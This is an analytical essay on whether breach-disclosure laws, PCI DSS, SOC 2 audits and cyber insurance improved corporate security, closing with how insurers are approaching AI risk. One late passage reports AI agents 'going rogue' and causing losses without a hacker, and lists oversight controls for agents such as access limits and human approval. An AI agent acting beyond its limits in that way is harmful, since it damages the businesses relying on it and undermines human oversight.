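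Researchers disagree about whether the laws reduced identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues compared identity theft reports to the FTC from states with and without such laws, before and after each law took effect. Their 2008 draft covered 2002 to 2006 and found no statistically significant effect. The published version (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) extended the data to 2009 and found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent.

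Comparing states could be misleading if they passed disclosure laws because identity theft was rising there, but Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner. Joe Simitian, who co-wrote California's law, said it passed partly because of a spelling error and an unrelated concern with digital signatures. If accidents like these decided when states acted, comparing them is closer to a fair experiment.

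A harder problem is that the FTC's data include identity theft from all causes, such as stolen wallets and rubbish. According to the published study, breaches cause at most 35 percent of the thefts whose origin is known. If the laws reduced reported identity theft by 6.1 percent solely by preventing thefts that began with a breach, they must have prevented at least a sixth of such thefts. That is a large effect to expect from letters that most recipients don't act on, unless firms also improved their security.

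The result looks weaker when later years are included. Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, in results Vaaler presented at a 2023 conference, also found a fall of about 5 percent for 2005 to 2010. When they extended the period to 2019, the estimate shrank to about 3 percent, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The early laws may have worked better than the later ones. A national company that had already changed its practices for California and New York would have had little left to change when Alabama passed a law in 2018.

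Kesari tried to estimate the effects of the laws' provisions separately. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states without it, choosing the weights so that the mix closely matched the state's identity theft rate in the years before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates after adoption.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
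|---|---|
| Any disclosure law | −5.6% |
| Firms must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Firms must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| A fixed deadline for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Consumers may sue | −3.4% |
| Disclosure if thieves take encrypted data and the key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches that the firm judges low-risk | +4.9% |

These figures fit the idea that regulators and credit agencies can do more with a warning than most consumers can. But the summary includes no margins of error, so a gap of two or three points between provisions may be due to chance. States also often adopted several provisions together, so their separate effects are hard to tell apart. An earlier regression study by Sullivan and Maniff, which Kesari discusses, reached the opposite conclusion about deadlines, encryption rules and low-risk exemptions. The two studies used different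 methods and covered different years, and it would be unwise to design a law around either one alone.

The increase in the last row is odd. Kesari suggests that the exemption may improve security, because a firm that wants to use it has to investigate the breach and show that the danger is low. Stricter disclosure might also have encouraged more victims to report thefts, but he thinks there is little evidence for this.

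### Why it is hard to count breaches

Counting breaches is an unreliable way to test whether the laws reduced them, because researchers mostly know about breaches through the disclosures the laws require. Suppose firms in a state suffer 100 breaches a year and reveal 20. A new law leads them to improve their security, so breaches fall to 80, but it also makes them reveal 60. The public count triples even though the real number has fallen by a fifth.

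Greenwood and Vaaler nevertheless used public counts for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019. They found that the laws had no significant effect on the number of breaches or of exposed records, even when they separated hacks from employees' mistakes. Vaaler concludes that the laws don't work, but that is stronger than the figures justify. The main estimate for the number of breaches is a fall of about 3 percent, with a margin of error from a 23 percent fall to a 21 percent rise, both approximate. The laws could therefore have reduced breaches by a useful amount, especially if they also made more breaches public.

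Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, followed individual firms and reached a different result. They too compared changes as states passed laws at different times, and found that breaches fell significantly at firms that came under a law. The fall was larger at firms that relied heavily on sensitive customer data, where a disclosure law should matter most. Extra reporting cannot easily explain the fall, because it would raise the count. The finding is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than Greenwood and Vaaler's failure to find an effect. But it still depends on the breaches that became public, and a firm that stops looking for intruders will also report fewer breaches.

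### What the laws did to security budgets

Even if researchers settled how disclosure laws affected identity theft, they would still have to look at what firms did to learn whether the laws created customers for the security industry. Identity theft may fall because victims freeze their credit after receiving a breach letter, even if the firm has bought nothing, and it may rise because criminals become more skilled, even if every firm has bought more security.

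The most detailed evidence concerns web servers, the programs that deliver websites. Their makers regularly release new versions to fix security flaws, and an out-of-date server is easier to attack. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, used records from the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, to see which versions 213,810 companies were running. He then compared firms headquartered in California with firms elsewhere, before and after Senate Bill 1386.

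The law led Californian firms to run software that was 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer, or about ten days on average and about a month for the most popular sites. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest, but he may have underestimated it, because many firms in the comparison group outside California had Californian customers and so had to obey the law too. The study also covers a kind of investment that is largely left out of spending totals. Updates for these programs are usually free, but somebody has to test and install them, and may have to rewrite parts of the website.

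Kim and colleagues found that firms under a disclosure law were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Like the server updates, these changes took mostly staff time and management attention, so sellers of security products may have gained little from them. Other influences on spending were also growing. For example, the payment card companies published their own security rules in December 2004, just before most states passed disclosure laws, so an increase in a retailer's security budget in 2006 could have been a response to either the card rules or a state law.

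None of these studies measures a security budget in dollars, so nobody can say how much of the industry's growth came from disclosure laws. The small effects fit what is known about the costs of disclosure. In the worked example, a law that moved a third of the outside losses onto the firm raised the firm's optimal spending by 29 percent. Disclosing a typical breach leads to a brief dip in the share price and the expense of sending letters, which together move much less than a third of the outside losses onto the firm. Firms that had suffered an attack had a stronger reason to buy security, but even their purchases did not move far ahead of those of similar firms that had reported no attacks.

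Encryption is the most plausible case of a disclosure law creating demand for a particular product. Murciano-Goroff cites a 2011 study by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states whose laws exempted encrypted records from disclosure. In those states, a hospital that encrypted its records knew it would not have to notify its patients if a laptop went missing. Most other security purchases only made a breach less likely, by an amount the buyer could not measure.

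## How compliance rules created buyers

A disclosure law lets a firm decide how to protect its data, while a compliance rule lists the protections and requires the firm to show an auditor, regulator or customer that it has them. For example, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers every business that handles card payments, and a change to a few words of the standard has changed what many of those businesses must buy.

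### A rule that works through contracts

PCI DSS is a private rule, not a law. The PCI Security Standards Council, formed by Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB, maintains it. The standard has 12 broad requirements, on subjects such as firewalls, passwords and encryption, and 79 more detailed ones under them, according to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020).

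The card companies had a reason to write PCI DSS. When thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the banks that issued the cards have to replace them and often cover the fraud, while the shop may lose very little. The standard shifts part of that cost back onto the shop.

The Council does not enforce its standard. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* explains that Visa enforces it for Visa cards through the banks. To take cards, a shop needs an account with an acquiring bank, which collects its card payments. The card companies hold the bank responsible for its shops' compliance, and the bank writes that duty into its contract with each shop. A shop that stops filing compliance reports can lose its account, and a bank that stops filing them can lose its membership of the card network.

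How closely a business is checked depends on how many transactions it handles. A business with more than 6 million a year needs an on-site audit by an assessor from the Council's approved list, who inspects network settings and interviews staff. Businesses with between 1 and 6 million sometimes need one too. Everyone else fills in a questionnaire about their own security and hires a company to scan their systems over the internet every three months. The standard therefore directly created customers for auditors and scanning companies, in addition to sellers of anything else a business had to buy to pass. In April 2019 the Council listed 97 approved scanning companies.

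A card company can fine the acquiring bank but not the merchant, though the bank usually passes the fine on. LexisNexis (2013) reported that the fines may be in the thousands of dollars, while the bill for the banks' losses after a breach can reach millions, enough to close a small merchant. It also reported that most merchants never read the terms that make them liable for these charges. Merchants who don't know about the penalties are unlikely to buy much security because of them.

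### TJX and Visa's deadline

In January 2007 the American retailer TJX disclosed that intruders had broken into its payment systems. They had stolen the details of at least 45.7 million cards, according to Digital Transactions' *Scope of TJX Breach Has Some Questioning Attainability of PCI*, in what was then the largest card breach on record. Computerworld's *One year later* recounts that banks sued TJX, alleging that it had failed nine of the required controls.

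Visa already knew that TJX had serious problems. *Visa Gave TJX Until 2009 to Get PCI Compliant* (Schuman, 2007) describes court documents that include a December 2005 letter in which Visa allowed the retailer to stay non-compliant until the end of 2008. The thieves had broken in months before Visa sent the letter.

After the breach, Visa fined TJX's bank, Fifth Third, $880,000 for not pushing the retailer to comply, according to The Green Sheet, a trade magazine. TJX then agreed to pay $40.9 million, more than 40 times as much, to reimburse the banks that had issued the Visa cards. As part of the settlement, Visa dropped some pending fines and cancelled another, Digital Transactions reported.

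Visa's counts of its largest American merchants complicate the idea that the TJX breach frightened other retailers into complying. eWeek, Digital Transactions' *Visa Reports Progress on PCI Among Large and Small Merchants* and Schuman (2008), in *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing*, reported the counts at the time.

| Date | Largest merchants in compliance | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | 18% | |
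| December 2006 | 36% | Visa announces rewards and a deadline |
| End of March 2007 | 35% | TJX discloses its breach in January |
| July 2007 | 40% | |
| October 2007 | 65% | Visa's deadline passes on 30 September |
| End of 2007 | 77% | |

Compliance hardly moved in the first months after TJX's disclosure. It jumped by 25 percentage points between July and October, around a deadline that Visa had announced a month before anyone outside knew of the breach. Merchants that missed the deadline lost access to Visa's best transaction rates, and Schuman (2007), in *Visa*, put the promised fines at $25,000 a month. That is $300,000 a year, which a national retailer can afford. The better rates could be worth far more, as much as $10 million to $20 million a year for the largest merchants, by an estimate that eWeek quoted. (They were not worth that to everyone. The favourable rate that Visa later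 gave back to TJX saved it an estimated $210,000.)

The TJX breach may still have mattered. Complying takes months, and half of the largest merchants were still making repairs in July, so some of those who finished in the autumn could have started because of the breach. The news may also have made Visa's threats more believable. But the deadline explains the timing better, and the TJX case shows how little the standard had achieved while Visa was granting extensions.

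### From a choice to a firewall

A web application is the program behind a website, such as one that takes a shop's orders and looks up accounts. In a common attack called SQL injection, the attacker types database commands into a box on the page, such as the user name box, and a badly written application passes them to its database, which runs them. An ordinary firewall does not usually prevent this, because it has to let visitors reach the site.

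Requirement 6.6 of PCI DSS gave businesses two ways to deal with such attacks. They could review the application's code or test the application for flaws, and then fix what they found. Or they could install a web application firewall, which checks what visitors send to the website and blocks anything that looks like an attack.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) says that using both a review and a firewall would be ideal, but that the cost and complexity might be too much for some businesses. It adds that a properly run review can protect a site as well as a firewall or better, provided that the business fixes the flaws before the site goes live. A company could use its own staff for the review, as long as they did not answer to the managers of the application they were testing. A business with skilled employees could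 therefore meet the requirement without buying anything, while one that chose a firewall usually bought it from a vendor.

Version 4 of the standard kept this choice as requirement 6.4.1 until 31 March 2025, when requirement 6.4.2 replaced it. The new requirement calls for "an automated technical solution to detect and prevent web-based attacks", according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How should PCI DSS v4.x requirements noted as superseded by another requirement*.

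A company now needs such a tool to pass this requirement, even if it reviews its code carefully and fixes every flaw. A working filter is enough to pass even if the code is poor, although other parts of the standard cover how developers write software. The requirement does not name a web application firewall. It also lets the tool raise an alert instead of blocking the attack, if someone investigates immediately, according to the copy of the standard at WithPCI.

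Sellers filled in the product name that the rule left out. SiteWall's *PCI DSS 4.0 Compliance Deadline* (2025) told readers that a web application firewall was mandatory and warned, "Only 14 Days Left!" Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists its own web application firewall as a way to meet the requirement. Imperva, another seller, has told investors that its products simplify regulatory compliance as well as stop hackers. This marketing is good evidence of where sellers expected to find customers, but it doesn't show how many extra firewalls they sold because of the rule.

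There was a reasonable case for the new wording. A code review describes an application as it was on one day, and developers may add a new flaw the next week, while a filter runs all the time. A filter is also easier to audit, because the assessor can check its settings and logs, whereas judging a code review means judging the people who did it. Rules written for auditors will probably tend to favour products over careful work, because products are easier for an auditor to see.

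Statutes vary in the same way. The American health privacy law, HIPAA, requires hospitals and insurers to assess their risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, which leaves them a lot of freedom over what to buy. The FTC's Safeguards Rule, which covers lenders and other non-bank financial firms, is much more specific. It requires a second proof of identity at log-in and, unless the firm monitors its systems continuously, an annual penetration test. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 concerns the accuracy of listed companies' accounts, so it mostly creates work for auditors, who have to test the computer systems that produce the figures. The European Union's NIS2 directive covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, with maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover for the most important organisations. It also requires the organisations it covers to manage risks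 from their suppliers, which gives them a reason to ask those suppliers for proof of security.

### Customers who ask for a report

Many firms buy security because a customer will not sign a contract without it. A company that hands its payroll or customer records to a supplier can't easily inspect the supplier's systems, so it asks for a SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a set of examinations that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) established in 2011. An independent accountant tests the supplier's controls over security and sometimes other matters, such as privacy or availability. According to *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* in the Journal of Accountancy, many suppliers want the report because a contract with a business partner requires one.

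In *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, Schoenfeld finds that about 29 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, get SOC audits. Companies that manage data for corporate customers are more likely to get one. The SOC report on Amazon's cloud business covers 92 controls. Schoenfeld estimates that companies with these audits pay about $900,000 a year more in audit-related fees than similar companies without them. Because this estimate comes from comparing different companies, it may include other work that such companies tend to buy. Alphabet, Google's parent, disclosed that it paid $6.2 million for SOC audits in 2018.

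Small companies now face the same demand. Drata, which sells compliance software, says that younger and smaller firms are getting SOC 2 reports (Turner, *SOC 2 Becoming an Early Priority for B2B Companies*). During New York's Tech Week in June 2026, its competitor Scytale put up billboards telling start-ups that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*). Both companies gain if start-ups believe this, so their claims are weak evidence of how large the demand is. Scytale's choice of message is more informative, because it was aimed at founders who feared losing a sale, and a founder can fear that without expecting to be hacked.

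This means the supplier's decision no longer depends only on what a breach would cost it. If a $50,000 report wins a $500,000 contract, the supplier will buy the report even if it thinks a breach is very unlikely. But because it is buying the report to win the contract, it gains nothing extra from a stricter examination unless the customer can tell the difference.

### Who pays the auditor

The supplier pays for its own SOC 2 examination, and the customer relies on the result. The supplier wants a clean report quickly and cheaply, and it can hire a different accountant next year. The Common Criteria evaluations that Anderson criticised had the same weakness.

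Software companies have added a second source of pressure. Dozens now sell tools that collect evidence for an examination, and some promise compliance within weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so they refer customers to accountants who can. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns about contracts in which the software company sets the accountant's fee, fixes the deadline or may observe the audit. An accountant who gets most of their clients from one such company would risk losing that business by failing many of them.

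Terry O'Brien of Schellman, a firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, told Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some providers were identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with the cheap providers, so it has its own reason to complain, but the AICPA is concerned too. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA told accountants who review other firms' work that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, and that they may need to compare about five if they see warning signs. It also told them that examinations with identical risk assessments and tests for different clients break professional standards.

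The most serious public accusation is against Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of faking compliance for hundreds of customers (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). According to a newsletter from Inc., Delve disputes this and says its reports look alike because the industry uses standard templates. The accusation is unproven, so little should depend on it.

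Schoenfeld defends SOC auditors on the ground that they follow the same independence rules as the auditors of company accounts. The audited company pays the auditor in both cases. However, a public regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors of listed companies' accounts, and its inspections do not cover SOC 2 work.

Those inspections may improve clients' security. Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, compared clients of auditors that the regulator had inspected for the first time with clients of auditors still awaiting inspection. After an inspection, clients were 0.4 percentage points less likely to suffer a breach in a given year, a fall of about 20 percent. The result is only weakly significant, and breaches began falling the year before the inspection, which weakens the case that the inspection caused the fall. Liu also found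 that after one client of an auditor had a breach, the auditor's clients in other states became about 40 percent less likely to have one. An auditor can probably improve a client's security if it has a reason to look hard.

### Whether compliance improves security

The retailer Target had passed its PCI DSS assessment before thieves took 40 million card numbers from it in 2013. TJX, which was also breached, had not passed. Neither case is much evidence of how often compliance prevents a breach, because prevented breaches don't make the news.

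In a more useful test, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle find from outside. They bought or took free trials of six commercial scanning services, four of which were on the Council's approved list. After each scan, they fixed only what the service required, then scanned again until it certified the shop.

| Scanning service | List price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left on the certified site |
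|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which share a system | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6, not approved | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3, not approved | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

The standard does not require shops to fix a few of the remaining flaws, but every service certified a site that still had serious ones. None of the services detected that customers could log in over an unencrypted connection. Some found a database open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure, and certified the site anyway.

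The prices look like those in a market for lemons. Two services ran on the same scanning system, but one charged six times as much as the other. Scanner 2 did the best work, but a merchant who only wanted the certificate had reason to avoid it because it cost more and demanded more repairs. When the researchers ran their own gentle scanner on 1,203 real online shops, 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. This is strong evidence against the scans that most merchants rely on, but we can't judge the on-site audits of large retailers from it.

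The same experiment also supports the rule's defenders, who say that even a low standard improves the worst performers. The original shop had a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. That hole was closed before any of the six services issued a certificate. A minimum standard is meant for companies careless enough to leave such a hole open.

One of the most useful parts of PCI DSS may be its ban on storing the security codes and PINs that help a thief use a stolen card. The ban costs merchants almost nothing to obey and leaves security companies little to sell, since thieves can't steal data that a merchant has deleted. By July 2007, 96 percent of Visa's largest merchants had certified that they were not storing this data, while only 40 percent met the whole standard.

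Studies of whole organisations mostly point the same way, but they are hard to interpret. A survey of 670 security practitioners, sponsored by Imperva (2011), found that most organisations complying with PCI DSS had suffered fewer breaches or none, yet most of the practitioners did not think the standard had improved security. They may have been right if the organisations that complied were simply better run. Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, found that companies that failed Sarbanes-Oxley control audits accounted for all the credit card breaches he studied and about a third of the breaches by insiders. The audits therefore seem to reflect something about a company's security, though an auditor who knows about a breach may also be more likely to fail the company.

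Britain deliberately set a low minimum standard with its Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies organisations that have a short list of basic controls. An evaluation published by the UK government cites a 2015 study in which those controls dealt with 99 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, compared with none without the controls. The UK government also says that certified organisations are 92 percent less likely to make a claim on their insurance. That figure probably overstates the scheme's effect, because organisations that volunteer for certification are likely to be careful already. The 2015 study is better evidence because it examined the controls themselves.

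A minimum standard only helps the organisations it reaches. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that under 1 percent of eligible British organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate (just over 31,000 of more than 5 million). Card companies can enforce their standard more easily, because a shop cannot take cards without a bank. But Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status* (2015) shows 95 percent compliance among its 476 largest American merchants and only "moderate" compliance among the roughly 5 million smallest, which handled about a third of its transactions.

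## What cyber insurance did and did not do

Insurers have to pay claims when a customer is breached, so they have a reason to find out whether its security works. An auditor who passes a careless firm usually loses nothing if that firm is breached. American officials hoped to use the insurers' incentive to improve security. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought together about 60 insurers, risk managers, security specialists, academics and officials near Washington. The department's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012) records the hope that insurers would learn which protections prevented losses and charge less to firms that adopted them. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* had described the same logic years earlier.

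The model for cyber insurance was fire insurance. In *The Role of Cyber Insurance in Risk Management*, Finan (2016) told Congress that fire insurers had identified safety measures that later became conditions of cover, and even of building permits. Finan had led the DHS initiative to find the cyber equivalent of sprinklers.

### What a discount could achieve

The earlier example shows how this might have happened. A breach would cost the firm $4 million, and the firm spends $347,000 on security, which leaves an 11 percent chance of a breach. Now suppose an insurer agrees to pay $3 million of the loss, for a premium that does not depend on the firm's security. The firm now stands to lose only $1 million from a breach, so it cuts its security spending to about $124,000, and the chance of a breach doubles to 22 percent. Economists use the term moral hazard for people taking less care because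 somebody else bears the loss.

The insurer can now expect to pay out 0.224 × $3 million, or about $671,000. If the firm went back to spending $347,000 on security, the insurer's expected payout would fall by half, or about $335,000. The extra security would cost the firm $224,000 and save it $112,000 in expected uninsured losses, so the firm would need a premium discount of at least $112,000 to agree. Any discount between $112,000 and $335,000 leaves both sides better off, as long as the insurer can tell that the firm is better protected.

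Even a perfect discount would only bring the firm's spending back to $347,000, short of the $607,000 that would be best for everyone. The other $6 million of harm falls on customers, and the insurer has no reason to care about it unless a court can make the firm pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) likewise argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make AI companies pay for the harm they do to others unless the law makes them liable.

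### How the market grew

Tyler Moore, who later led the interviews with security executives, told the DHS workshop that insurers had sold some form of computer insurance since the late 1970s. Few customers made claims in the 1990s. After the millennium bug and the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began excluding computer losses from general business policies, and customers who wanted that protection had to buy it separately.

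California's breach-disclosure law led more companies to buy cyber insurance. People who learned that a company had lost their data could sue, and even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 estimate that an average breach cost a firm $1.07 million in legal expenses, compared with $170,000 for notifying people. Early policies mainly covered these legal bills. The disclosure laws also gave insurers data for setting prices, which they lacked for most other kinds of attack.

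More than 50 insurers sold cyber policies by 2012, though one insurer at the workshop estimated that only about a quarter of companies had a policy. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) puts the American market at $16.6 billion, but that is close to common estimates for the whole world, so the American market is probably smaller. As a world total, $16.6 billion would equal about 7 percent of what customers spend on security products and services.

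### Questionnaires and crude prices

Jason Averill, a fire safety engineer, had explained at the workshop why the comparison with fire might fail. Fire follows stable physical laws, and investigators had collected decades of statistics on what ignited first. Only about 7 percent of American fires were arson, and unsophisticated juveniles set most of those. Hackers are often skilled and change their methods when defences improve, and one attack can reach millions of computers.

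By 2016 Finan thought insurers might one day find cybersecurity's equivalent of the fire sprinkler but were "not there yet". Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, had stopped sending customers hundreds of technical questions and usually asked 20 to 25 basic ones, enough to weed out only the worst-prepared companies. Some also tried to judge whether senior managers took security seriously.

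Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, describe longer questionnaires with the same weakness. A company can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at log-in, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers couldn't easily see such gaps, so most set premiums by the customer's revenue and industry. That may keep an insurer solvent, but two companies with the same revenue in the same industry pay about the same even if one has much better security.

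Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) explains that many insurers kept using questionnaires instead of inspecting customers more closely, because they feared that annoyed customers might go to a less demanding rival. Insurers also learned less from claims than officials had hoped. The lawyers they supplied after a breach sometimes didn't want investigators to record which protections had been in place, for fear of lawsuits, so the insurer had little idea what would have prevented the breach.

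DHS tried to fill this gap by getting about 10 insurers and brokers and 25 security professionals to plan an anonymous database of incidents. They agreed on 16 kinds of information to collect, including which controls had failed and what the incident cost. DHS did not build the database itself, and an insurer that paid for one would also have been helping its competitors.

### After the ransomware losses

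In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced a surge in claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They hadn't expected the surge, because past data breaches were a poor guide to a crime that stops the victim's whole business. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

Insurers became more demanding. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that they now generally require multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on laptops and servers. They also scan customers' systems continuously, sometimes with help from cloud companies, instead of relying only on an annual form. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI, so he has an interest in the industry's reputation. But Schwarcz and Wolff also accept that insurers sometimes require particular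 controls, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

It is harder to say whether insured firms became safer. Firms that buy insurance may be more careful than others, or may buy it because they know they are exposed. They also have a reason to report incidents that uninsured firms would keep quiet. So simply comparing the two groups could make insurance look more or less effective than it is.

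Mathematical models give some reason for pessimism about whether insurance improves security. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) cites three studies in which insurance lowers the security of a network even as it reduces each member's costs. It also cites a later model in which insurance improves security if the customer's precautions change the insurer's view of the risk more than they change the customer's own. These results are not observations of real firms, but they fit the worked example, in which a policy weakens precautions if it ignores them but can restore them if it rewards them.

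The record suggests that insurers created demand for a few protections that they could name in a contract and check from outside, but there is little sign that they rewarded careful security more generally. Insurance can also be profitable without making anyone safer, and Trout himself attributes much of cyber insurers' profits to crude measures such as company size.

### Whether AI insurance will repeat this

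Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do no better with AI. Companies rarely have to report harm from AI systems, so insurers see a small and unrepresentative sample of incidents. Even good records can become outdated when new models appear. AI systems are also at least as hard to inspect as computer networks, and specialists disagree about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes by driverless cars, which are frequent and hard to hide.

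Their other objection is that one fault could hit many customers at once, because a few companies supply the models that most others use. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each of which pays $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $10 million, and a premium of $12,000 from each customer brings in $12 million. If every customer relies on the same model and only a fault in that model causes claims, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average cost is the same, but the insurer would need a huge reserve to pay all the claims at once.

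Trout agrees that insurers could fail in these ways but thinks governments and insurers can design the market to avoid it. He thinks missing data matters less for AI because an insurer can hire people to attack a live system and see what goes wrong, which it could never do with a nuclear reactor. This is a good answer for common failures, but as with penetration tests, a clean result is weak evidence that the system is safe.

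Trout also argues that insurers can sometimes profit when one customer's precautions also protect other people. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets only part of the benefit, because the neighbours' houses become safer too, but an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) therefore favours one specialised insurer for the few leading AI developers, ideally a mutual, which the developers would own and through which they would insure each other. It would cover only catastrophes, and the law would require developers to buy that cover and stop them from using a subsidiary as their only insurer. Trout researched the paper before joining AIUC and without its funding.

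Nuclear power is his best precedent. Insurers inspect nuclear plants, and in the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. That turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. This is evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster without much data when they know they will have to pay for it. But reactors change slowly and government inspectors watch them as well, so it's hard to know how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurers.

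The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff want the law to require incident reports, audits and tests. Trout also wants transparency rules, and doubts that the catastrophe insurer he proposes will appear unless the government intervenes. Neither side expects an ordinary insurance market to make the most dangerous AI systems safe.

### What insurers sold in late 2026

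Large American insurers have been excluding AI from their general policies, much as they excluded computer losses after 2001. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, made three exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) available to insurers. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed to use these or similar clauses, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026.

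That number counts how many times insurers obtained the option, not how many customers lost cover. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes said in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the clauses until customers renewed their policies. Many other policies still don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), so insurers and customers are left to argue about whether it is covered after a loss.

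Some insurers, especially in Britain, are instead stating what they will cover. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reported in September that Beazley had added wording on AI-related attacks to its cyber policy and that CFC had added AI cover to its intellectual property policy. Cyber insurers are also revising their definitions because an AI agent can cause a loss without a hacker, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Abraham and Sharkey expect these "tiny bits" of AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to grow. Even then, insurers had no reliable way to verify customers' controls.

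AIUC, Trout's employer, is trying to build the verification in from the start. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, including human oversight and keeping an agent's code in an isolated environment. Outside specialists must attack the system every three months, and an independent party checks compliance. According to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026), the first coding platform to earn the certificate was Lovable, whose software writes applications for people who mostly can't program. Lovable's customers get cover through the insurance market Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard is meant to prevent.

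This improves on a SOC 2 report, because whoever insures a badly tested agent stands to lose money. How strongly that motivates AIUC to be careful depends on how much of each loss it bears itself, rather than other insurers at Lloyd's. Like many SOC 2 customers, Lovable is buying so that corporate purchasing departments will approve its product.

### Which safety work insurers would support

An insurer is most likely to require work that prevents claims while the policy is in force and leaves evidence the insurer can check. For AI agents, that could mean regular testing against attacks, limits on what an agent can access or spend, human approval for risky actions, and records of what the agent did. Customers would have to pay for most of this to get cover. The insurer might pay for investigations after an incident and for better data on claims.

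Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, is a poor fit for insurance funding. It may take years to produce results, while insurers typically renew policies every year, and competing insurers would benefit from any published discovery. Insurers have sometimes paid for shared research, such as crash-safety ratings for cars, but there they could learn from a steady stream of similar accidents. A mutual insurer covering every leading developer would have a stronger reason to pay, because the benefit would stay among its members, but nobody has yet formed one.

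The largest harms are beyond what insurers can pay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in its October 2026 filing to sell shares that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance had not fully paid for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

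Trout puts the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, at about $10 billion, and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. If insurers had covered all of NotPetya's damage, the payouts would have equaled about 60 percent of a year's cyber premiums at today's level. Covering a disaster that cost as much as the pandemic cost the United States would take more than 900 years of those premiums.

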